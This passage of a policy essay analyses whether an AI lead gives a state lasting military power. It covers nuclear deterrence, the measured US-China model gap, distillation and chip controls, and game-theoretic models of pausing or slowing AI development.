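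Mitre presented this as a possibility to plan for, without estimating its probability. His example, software, is the easiest kind of weapon to produce suddenly, because it can run on any suitable computer as soon as someone copies it. Mythos Preview is a small step towards such a weapon, and so far defenders have had time to respond.

A physical weapon needs much more than a design. Engineers have to build and test prototypes, often until they break. Factories need machine tools, explosives, metals and chips, and soldiers have to learn to use and repair the weapon. AI can shorten the design work and replace some tests with simulations, but engineers still have to fire a rocket motor on a test stand. Even the atomic bomb, the best historical example of a wonder weapon, depended on factories. Los Alamos, where scientists designed it, accounted for only about 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's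 cost, and most of the rest went to producing uranium and plutonium.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more optimistic about speed. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware roughly tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because so much of the cost is office work. In the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, he found that research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent went on production, including materials, components and technicians' wages.

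If AI made all the research and administration free, the companies would still have to pay the 31 to 51 per cent that goes on production, so their costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach Pimpale's tenfold saving, production would also have to become 68 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale argues that the price of bought components includes a lot of office work too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But much of the difference pays for research and qualification testing, and tests take time on real equipment.

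### Economic growth

A richer state can pay for more ships, missiles and soldiers. For AI to produce this kind of power, companies must first use it to raise output, and the government must then tax the extra income and spend it on forces that take years to build. The effect on military budgets depends on how much AI speeds up growth, which is uncertain. If AI adds one percentage point a year to a country's growth and nothing to its rival's, the country's economy gains about 10 per cent on the rival's in ten years, compared with about 150 per cent if AI adds ten points a year.

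The first case would hardly change the military balance, while the second could transform it. History supports the link between wealth and military strength, but there is no comparable record of AI making one great power's economy grow much faster than another's. Wealth also only loosely predicts military power. The Soviet Union had a much smaller economy than the United States but kept up with it in nuclear weapons for decades by spending a larger share of its economy on its armed forces.

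### Disarming a nuclear opponent

A state can be far ahead in all these respects and still be unable to force a nuclear-armed rival to give in, because the rival may have a second strike, the ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) credit this ability with helping to keep the United States and the Soviet Union from total war, since each could expect to be destroyed if it attacked the other.

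States protect their ability to retaliate by spreading their weapons among places that are hard to find or destroy. An attacker would have to disable all of them within minutes. Pimpale sets out what such an attack would require and how AI might help.

| What the attacker must do | Why it is hard | What AI-designed systems might add |
|---|---|---|
| Find and sink missile submarines | They move, and the sea hides them | Satellites that look for wakes, and underwater drones that follow submarines |
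| Find and destroy mobile launchers | Crews disperse them in a crisis | Constant radar coverage from space |
| Destroy underground silos | They need almost a direct hit and can launch fastest | Faster and more accurate missiles |
| Prevent a launch on warning, before the first warhead lands | Sensors detect missiles in flight | Shorter flight times, and cyber attacks that confuse or delay the warning |
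| Stop the missiles that survive | Interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in space |

In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. They say that if it did, one state could gain an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate others, but they conclude that AI probably won't undermine deterrence. They also discuss this conclusion in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*.

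To prevent retaliation, an attack on a country's nuclear forces would have to be almost perfect. Suppose the country has 100 submarines, silos and mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, the attacker would need about a 99.95 per cent chance against each. Missile defence would help, but if one submarine escaped with 100 warheads and interceptors stopped 90 of them, ten would still get through.

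An attacker also cannot rehearse the whole operation against a real opponent, so its leader would be risking the country's cities on an untested plan. Pimpale writes that laser satellites could detect a submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather, and that radar shows wakes only under certain conditions. Submarines can avoid detection by slowing down or hiding under Arctic ice. The defender can also respond with decoys, more launchers and a higher state of alert.

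Pimpale replies that deterrence has held more because missile defense is expensive than because it is physically difficult. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a state deterring an attack can always afford to add missiles faster than the attacker adds interceptors. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missiles still cost $1 million, the attacker could add interceptors faster than its rival added missiles.

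That would be a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. The rival's missiles would probably become cheaper too, because a country behind in AI could still use it to cut costs. An attacker would also need years to launch thousands of satellites and interceptors, and the country they threatened would see the launches.

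His argument is stronger when the arsenal is small. If there are ten launchers instead of 100, an attacker with the same 99 per cent chance of destroying each one has a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. A leading state might therefore be able to disarm a minor nuclear power long before it could disarm Russia or China. Pimpale also argues that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make leaders less reluctant to use them.

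His argument is most persuasive about the period before any state can disarm another. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack could build more weapons, prepare to launch on warning or sabotage its rival's data centres. Each of these makes war by mistake more likely, even if the fear turns out to be unfounded.

### Speed and evidence

The table runs from the fastest route to the slowest.

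| Route | From a better model to usable power | Slowest step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack and defence | Hours to find a flaw, perhaps months or longer to reach a guarded network | Gaining access when attacking, installing repairs when defending | Strong for finding flaws, weak for military effects |
| Intelligence and decisions | Months, to fit a model into existing systems | Human checks and the supply of weapons | Wartime use, but no separate measure of the model's effect |
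| Weapons research and production | Years | Testing, manufacture and training | Cost estimates and forecasts |
| Economic growth | A decade or more, unless growth speeds up enormously | Building factories and forces | Good on wealth and power, poor on AI and growth |
| Disarming a nuclear opponent | The mid-2030s in Pimpale's forecast, and possibly never against a large arsenal | Making every part work at the same moment | Forecasts only |

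The faster routes also tend to have stronger evidence behind them, partly because there has been time for some to appear. But their results tend not to last as long. Advantages from software flaws and intelligence can disappear within months once an opponent adapts, while factories, fleets and satellites last for decades. A state that wants lasting power from AI would have to stay ahead for most of the years it takes to build them.

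## How long a lead lasts before rivals catch up

Most recent estimates put the best American models four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, whereas building a fleet or a factory takes years. The gap has neither closed nor clearly widened since late 2024.

### The measured gap

The longest record of how far Chinese models lag American ones comes from Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch measured how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months through the end of 2025. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and never fell below four months.

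At the end of 2025 the best Chinese models scored about 145 and the best American one 154. Epoch AI separately calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a nine-point gap is roughly eight months. The gap looked smaller in early 2026, when open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight at the time.

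The US government's AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared AI models using a method from school exam design. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). Fitting this formula to thousands of results puts all the models on one scale, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

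In an evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's model scored 800, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high, so it should solve 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

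The next leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, came out on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched an American model from December in overall ability and one from February in cyber work, so it lagged by about six months overall and four months in cyber.

A month later the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the race had been "reset" overnight. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave the model 57 points on the testing firm's index of economically useful tasks, about the same as GPT-5.5. The top American models scored 59 and 60, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. GPT-5.5 was available by the start of May, which implies a lag of at least two and a half months. However, *On Kimi K3* points out that the model's preliminary score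 on the Epoch index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so Kimi K3 continued a steady pursuit and did not reset the race.

Some widely quoted estimates give the performance gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage, from which it is hard to infer how long a lead will last. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent. A small gap in scores can hide a large difference in errors, since a model that gets 95 per cent on a test makes two and a half times as many mistakes as one that gets 98. Scores also bunch together near the top of an easy test, whichever country is ahead. This may partly explain why Stanford's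 AI Index found in April that the gap had largely closed, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

Forecasts of when China will catch up have a poor record. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year, but by December no Chinese model had passed the score of OpenAI's o3, released in April. More recently, by contrast, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that China's lag may grow to as much as nine months.

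### Why the estimates differ

Kimi K3 was ahead of, level with or far behind American models, depending on the test. The results below come from Artificial Analysis, The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, and the joint British and American study *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
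|---|---|---|
| Designing web pages, rated by human voters | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| Office work on private data | 1,543 | 1,574 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| The hardest tier of a research mathematics test | About 39% | Close to 90% |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the program, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |

A developer can also choose which test results to publish. The tests DeepSeek selected implied that V4 Pro was two months behind, whereas CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests in advance, found a gap of eight months. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks were private, and DeepSeek's model did badly on both. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months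 behind on the private ones. The private results are a better guide to how a model will do on work it has not seen before, which includes most military work.

All these comparisons use release dates, so they miss models that developers have but haven't released. If an American company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it and a Chinese company releases its own immediately, the true gap is four months longer than the published one. Chinese companies may also hold models back. Anthropic has noticed them shifting from open release to keeping their best models proprietary.

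The simulated network attack shows how fast a particular ability can spread. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Kimi K3, released about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, completed it once in ten attempts. But nobody was defending that network, and Kimi K3's complete failure to take over a browser suggests that the lag is longer for harder targets.

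A country's military use of AI can also lag behind its models. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) summarises a report by the Center for a New American Security that put China 3 to 12 months behind in models. The report said Chinese models were good enough for intelligence analysis and operational planning, but their power needs and slow responses had so far prevented wide deployment. An army in that position gains more from better chips and software than from closing the gap on benchmarks.

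### How a lead erodes

Chinese developers have talented researchers and would make progress on their own. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate this homegrown capability from what the developers get from the United States, such as smuggled chips, stolen secrets and the outputs of American models.

Rivals can use some American advances for free. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and a much smaller OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Rivals gain even more from open weights, which contain the results of an expensive training run. DeepSeek built some of its models on Meta's Llama. Within China, DeepSeek releases a strong base model and other developers close the rest of the gap with further training, according to *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM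 Labs*.

Rivals also learn just from seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that o1 showed competitors where to put their effort. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a similar case in biology, where a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months. China has plenty of teams that could do this, and only one has to succeed. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026), Gul counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American leaders.

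Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer copy the stronger model's abilities without copying the method that produced them. It takes surprisingly little text. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such accounts are hard to detect because they average fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach legitimately.

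The American government took up the complaint after Kimi K3 appeared, and DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported fresh threats from the Trump administration. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is standard and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models.

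How much distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) has helped rivals catch up is disputed. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes a US official who says Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI, whose view falls between these, guesses that distillation lets a developer reach similar ability with several times less computing power, but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold shortage. A distilled model also loses some of the original's ability. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a graduate-level science test, while the smaller models DeepSeek distilled from it scored 62.1 per cent with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 per cent with 1.5 billion.

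The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain the unusual pattern in Kimi K3's results. American companies block many cyber requests on their public services, so a developer training a model on output from those services would find few exploits to copy but many good web pages.

A rival that stole a model's weights could immediately close the gap on that model. Arbel and Tokson think the data centres of private companies are easier to steal from than the government facilities that guard nuclear secrets. They mention one known breach of a major AI company and suspect that others have gone unnoticed. The rival would still need enough chips to run the model for many users, and would have to steal the next version too when it came out.

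Knowledge also spreads when researchers move between countries, but this movement probably favours the United States. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

### Chips, capital and secrecy

America's most durable advantage is computing power. In the podcast interview *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, estimated that the United States led China by about six months in models and by years in chips. He said the best Chinese chips were 60 to 70 per cent as good as those Nvidia made in 2022.

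| What the estimate compares | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's high-end AI compute in late 2025: US territory or companies against China | 75% to 15%, or 5 to 1 | Chivvis and Kahl |
| Spending on compute in 2025: Anthropic against MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined | More than 10 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Total computing power of the chips produced in 2026: Nvidia against Huawei | 25 to 1 | Analysis cited by Anthropic |
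| Compute available to each country's AI industry if Washington tightens its controls | About 11 to 1 | Study cited by Anthropic |

The ratios differ because the 25 to 1 ratio is based on Huawei's output, which excludes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own, smuggle in or rent in foreign data centres. The 5 to 1 ratio is the best guide to the two countries' positions in late 2025, and the 25 to 1 ratio shows where they could be heading if China had to rely mainly on its own factories.

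Export controls are meant to push China towards that position. The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips and, with its allies, of the machines that make them. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips, and it struggles to mass-produce the fast memory used with those chips. Sceptics reply that scarcity forces Chinese developers to become more efficient. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, answers that finding efficient methods itself takes compute. Epoch AI's figures support this, since AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments.

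China is less far behind than such a shortage would lead one to expect. Suppose, for illustration, that better chips and algorithms together raise the leader's effective compute tenfold a year. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be a year behind. A lag of seven months corresponds to only a 3.8-fold shortage, so efficiency and copying would have to make up the remaining factor of 2.6, which is roughly what Epoch AI thinks distillation could contribute.

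Epoch AI attributes the steady lag to a fairly steady gap in compute. It doesn't expect that gap to narrow much over the next two or three years, and thinks it could grow because American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Beyond the next two or three years, the forecast depends on smuggling, policy in Washington and how quickly Chinese chipmakers improve.

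Capital and secrecy also help preserve a lead, but they conflict. Investors pay for data centres because they expect customers, and a rival could use any customer's access to distil the model. A company that shows its best model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, protects its methods but gives up revenue. In June 2026 a US government order cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models. Such an order makes distillation harder, but it also shuts out allies and paying customers, who then have a reason to try a Chinese model.

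### A simple model of catching up

The contest between these forces can be written as one equation. Let x be the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's. Without any copying, the leader would pull ahead by an amount a each year. The follower closes a share d of the gap each year by copying and learning from the leader, so that

dx/dt = a − d·x

The gap, x, stops changing when the two terms are equal, at x = a/d. If a is 0.5 and d is 1, x settles at 0.5, making the leader about 1.6 times as capable. If d is 0.25 instead, x settles at 2 and the leader is about 7.4 times as capable. These values of a and d are illustrative, because nobody has measured either.

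It shows that a lead can last indefinitely without growing, as the American lead roughly has. If capability means the length of task a model can do, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, the recent pace in METR's tests, then the ratio of 1.6 is a lead of 2.6 months and the ratio of 7.4 is a lead of just over ten months. The measured gaps fall between the two.

Chip controls mainly raise a, while measures against distillation and theft lower d. Halving d doubles x and therefore squares the ratio, so reducing copying can be as valuable as doubling the leader's own advantage. After such a change, the gap takes about eight months to move halfway to its new level if d is 1, but nearly three years if d is 0.25.

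### Three historical comparisons

In August 1949 the Soviet Union ended the four-year American nuclear monopoly with a bomb closely modelled on the American plutonium design, which Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on. A month earlier, the CIA had considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The United States also had a small arsenal during its monopoly. It had about 50 bombs when Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and it responded with an airlift.

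Two lessons from the US nuclear monopoly apply fairly well to AI. Governments can badly misjudge a rival's progress, and a monopoly is of limited use while the leader is still building the forces to exploit it. The speed of Soviet copying is a weaker guide. Soviet engineers with a stolen design still had to find uranium and build reactors, whereas someone with stolen model weights needs only suitable chips. But a model stolen today may be outdated in a year, while a bomb from 1949 remained a terrifying weapon for decades.

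Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, doubts that being first matters most. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, that change many industries. He finds that they shift the balance of power over decades, toward the country that spreads them most widely through its economy. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained more ordinary mechanical engineers, spread machine tools through its factories and became the larger industrial power. Japan's lead in consumer electronics and memory chips a century later did not make it the leading economy either.

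Under Ding's theory, a seven-month lead in models matters little if the rival puts its models to use sooner. But the theory is about economic power, and in cyber operations the advantage can come within weeks of a new model. The theory also doesn't settle which country will win, since the United States could be better than its rival at spreading AI.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli give the best historical reason to expect a lasting lead. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that weapons have become so complex that a rival can no longer copy them from plans alone. Before the First World War, Germany could soon build its own version of HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that had made its predecessors obsolete. China, despite extensive cyber espionage, struggled for years to match American stealth fighters, especially their engines. Much of the necessary knowledge exists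 only in the experience of engineers and suppliers who have long worked together.

An AI model is more like the battleship than the stealth fighter, because a finished model is a file, and anyone who copies it gets all its abilities without needing the experience of the people who trained it. Chipmaking is closer to the stealth fighter. Arbel and Tokson think most AI knowledge leaks quickly, but they name stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make advanced chips as the strongest counterexamples, because leads in both have lasted for decades. The historical evidence therefore supports a lasting American lead in chips much better than a lasting lead in models.

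### Whether there is a race to win

Kahl forecasts an uneven bipolarity, in which the United States and China are the two AI powers and neither leads in everything. He sees the United States ahead in frontier models and compute. He considers China much closer or already ahead in most of the other contests, such as using AI throughout the economy and supplying it to other countries, and he thinks China is best placed to put AI into physical machines.

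Arbel and Tokson, law professors writing in the legal publication Lawfare, go further and argue that there is no race at all. Like Anthropic, they see no finish line, and they add that every advance soon spreads. In their view, a state could win lastingly only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission. They also see little to win commercially, because customers switch easily between models and often prefer a cheap one to the most capable.

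They are right that nobody has explained how a lead in models alone would become permanent. But the record of Mythos Preview suggests that the rewards of a temporary lead are more than "minimal", as they call them, because a few months are enough to find flaws in a rival's networks and repair one's own. Their claim that faster American progress brings Chinese progress forward fits the case of o1 and R1 well. If it held in general, though, the gap should have shrunk as progress sped up, and it hasn't clearly done so.

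The main reply to these precedents is that they don't apply to self-improving AI, because earlier weapons such as battleships couldn't design their successors. In the simple model, this feedback can be represented by replacing a with a + sx, where x is the gap. The gap then settles at a/(d − s). With a at 0.5, d at 0.25 and s at 0.1, the leader ends up 28 times as capable as the follower, instead of 7.4 times. If s reaches 0.25, the ratio grows without limit. The dispute is therefore about whether the feedback from AI research is stronger than the follower's ability to copy.

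Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to keep the feedback from AI self-improvement weak, and they think competitors will catch up once their own systems start to improve themselves. Epoch AI is less sure, because it thinks AI-assisted research could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same, since companies with more chips can run more copies of the best models as researchers. In September, Epoch's JS Denain said in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026) that the data OpenAI and Anthropic had published were not strong evidence of an imminent self-sustaining acceleration. METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed makes that possibility more serious but does not confirm it.

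American developers' choices about which models to sell could matter as much as the feedback. China has kept up while those developers sold nearly all their best models to the public. If they began to reserve the strongest ones for their own research, American research would speed up and Chinese developers would lose the outputs they learn from. The gap has been steady for the past two years, but it could then widen.

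## Whether the argument rules out a pause or slowdown

Opponents of a pause usually picture the United States stopping while China continues. The advantage argument is strong against that plan, at least if the pause is long. But "pause" and "slowdown" also refer to plans in which China would stop too, or in which the United States would slow down but stay ahead.

### Four proposals

In a one-state pause, a government temporarily stops its developers from training more capable models, whatever other countries do. A leading state can instead slow down while staying ahead, using part of its lead to work on safety. In a mutual slowdown, the leading states agree to limit how fast they develop AI. A national law or a treaty could also ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while allowing weaker systems.

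| Proposal | Effect on the leader's position | Where the advantage argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| One-state pause | The lead shrinks every month and may disappear | Strongly, if the pause outlasts the lead |
| Spending part of the lead | The lead shrinks but survives | Only if the size of the lead matters, and not just being ahead |
| Mutual slowdown | The lead survives if both sides comply | Mainly through the risk of cheating |
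| Ban on superintelligence | A national ban lets rivals pass, while a treaty lets them draw level below the limit | Strongly against a national ban, much less against a treaty |

The leading country keeps its lead under an agreement that limits the speed of AI development, but can lose it under one that limits capability. Suppose China is eight months behind and both countries halve their speed. China then needs 16 months to reach the present American level, so the American lead in months doubles. If both countries stop completely, China stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts. Under a ban on superintelligence, the United States would reach the capability limit first and have to stop there while China caught up.

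An American who wants to protect the lead should therefore prefer a limit on speed, and a Chinese negotiator should prefer a ceiling. But an American who thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage has a good reason to accept the ceiling, because it would also keep China from gaining that advantage.

### A pause by one state

A state deciding whether to pause alone has to weigh two dangers. One is a catastrophe caused by AI itself, for example because people lose control of it. The other is that a rival takes the lead. Pausing is better when

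(fall in the risk of catastrophe) × (cost of catastrophe) > (rise in the chance of a rival lead) × (cost of a rival lead)

Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, a rival lead would do 30, and a pause raises the chance of a rival lead by 40 percentage points. The pause then adds 0.4 × 30 = 12 units of expected harm, so to be justified it must cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 12 percentage points. A pause that cut the risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent would pass this test. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent could not support the pause on these figures, even if it removed the risk entirely.

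Nobody has measured these numbers, but the rule shows where people disagree. If a rival's lead brings only a temporary edge and the loss is 3, a pause has to lower the risk by just over one percentage point. If the lead brings world domination and the loss is 90, the pause has to lower the risk by more than 36 points. The length of the pause also matters. By most estimates, the best American models are four to eight months ahead, so a three-month pause would raise the chance of a Chinese lead far less than a two-year pause would.

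A pause also has to reduce the risk. If developers waited six months and then trained the same model in the same way, they would only postpone it. Dario Amodei used to reject calls for a pause partly for this reason. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that in 2023 nobody could say what to do with the extra time, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

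The calculation changes if the rival might cause the catastrophe itself. If China, once in the lead, would have a 10 per cent chance of causing it, the expected loss from a Chinese lead is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 30 = 37. The risk from American models then has to fall by almost 15 points to justify the pause, or by more than 20 points if the chance is 30 per cent. This is the best argument for a careful leader to keep going, because a pause does not make anyone safer if it only changes who takes the risk.

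Chinese developers may be skipping tests to keep up with American ones, in which case an American pause could lead them to test more. Any resulting fall in the risk from Chinese models would count in favour of the pause, so a smaller fall in the risk from American models would be enough to justify it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses a hypothetical example to show how much a decision to hold back depends on what a rival might do. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will develop superintelligence, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. In the example, the American government considers both outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead.

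With harms of 100 and 30, the answer depends on how likely China is to lose control. If China would certainly keep control, the expected harm is 0.2 × 30 = 6 from holding back and 0.1 × 100 = 10 from going ahead, so the United States should hold back. If China had an even chance of losing control, the expected harm from holding back would rise to 0.2 × (50 + 15) = 13, and the United States should go ahead. Going ahead becomes the better choice when China's chance of losing control exceeds about 29 per cent.

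Copying weakens the case against a pause, because a rival that learns from the leader's models slows down when the leader stops releasing new ones. If China is eight months behind and keeps its full speed, it catches up eight months into an American pause. If half of its speed came from copying, it needs 16 months. Suppose that, as a result, a pause raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 0.1 instead of 0.4. The pause then has to lower the risk of catastrophe by only three percentage points to be justified. Officials who blame distillation for most of China's progress therefore have less reason than others to fear a short pause, though few of them draw that conclusion.

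### Spending a lead on safety

A leader that slows down alone can delay its models by at most the length of its lead before its rival catches up. Suppose American developers start eight months ahead and work at half speed while Chinese developers work at full speed. The gap closes by half a month every month, so China catches up after 16 months. In that time American developers make eight months' worth of progress, which puts their models eight months behind where they would have been at full speed. A complete stop would also delay American models by eight months, but China would catch up after eight months instead of 16.

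If China relies partly on copying American models, an American slowdown would slow China too, so China would take longer to catch up. If China's speed fell to three quarters of its earlier rate, it would need 32 months to catch up, and by then American models would be 16 months behind where they would have been without the slowdown. Chip controls can also lengthen this time by slowing China.

Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on making models safe before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The present lead over China is too short to allow that delay unless China also slows down. This helps explain why he wants to combine a slowdown with strict export controls and talks with Beijing.

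*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of this choice. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of precaution. The model also includes a parameter called enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely, from 0 if it does not mind at all to 1 if it considers that as bad as a catastrophe.

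In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ and takes precaution s, and the enmity between the teams is e. To win, the follower must choose a precaution just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). Winning is better for the follower when s is greater than Δ/e, so a leader that wants to stay in front can take precautions only up to Δ/e.

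With losses of 100 and 30, enmity is 0.3. A leader ahead by 0.15 can take a precaution level of 0.15/0.3 = 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. A lead of 0.3 or more allows full precaution. If enmity doubles to 0.6, a leader ahead by 0.15 can take a precaution level of only 0.25, and the risk rises to 75 per cent. In this model, convincing each side that the other's victory would be twice as bad raises the risk as much as halving the lead.

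Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams and more information about the teams' capabilities both increase the danger. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how many precautions it would have to drop to win. This finding weakens the hope that openness will calm the race, but it covers only openness about capabilities. Knowing that a rival is taking precautions could reduce the danger, because neither side would have to guess whether the other was skipping them.

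The model gives some support to the case for a long American lead, since a large lead leaves room for safety. But it assumes that the race has a single end point and that the winner keeps its advantage, whereas Chinese developers have repeatedly matched American models within months. It also treats precautions only as a delay, though they can make an AI system more reliable and therefore more valuable to a hospital or an army.

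Competition between American companies also makes a slowdown difficult. Several companies share the country's lead over China, and one that slowed down alone could lose its customers to an American competitor within weeks. The United States can give up some of its lead to work on safety only if the government sets a common limit or lets the companies agree on one. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

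### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI companies. The term fits companies fairly well, because a company that gains customers keeps the profit while everyone shares the risk. It may fit states less well, since a government has to care about a disaster that kills its own citizens.

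Whether two states are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous racing is. This example keeps the earlier losses of 100 for a catastrophe and 30 for a rival's lead, and adds a gain of 10 for leading. If both states race, each has an even chance of leading. In the low-risk case, the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if one state races and 10 per cent if both do. In the high-risk case, the figures are 20 and 30 per cent. For simplicity, the losses from a catastrophe and from a rival's lead are added together.

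| What happens | Result for the state, low risk | Result for the state, high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | +5 | −10 |
| Both race | −20 | −40 |
| It alone holds back | −35 | −50 |

When the risk is low, each state does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (5 instead of 0) or races (−20 instead of −35). Both therefore race and get −20. A promise to hold back is worth little here, because each side would gain by breaking it. Only a penalty for racing would change the outcome.

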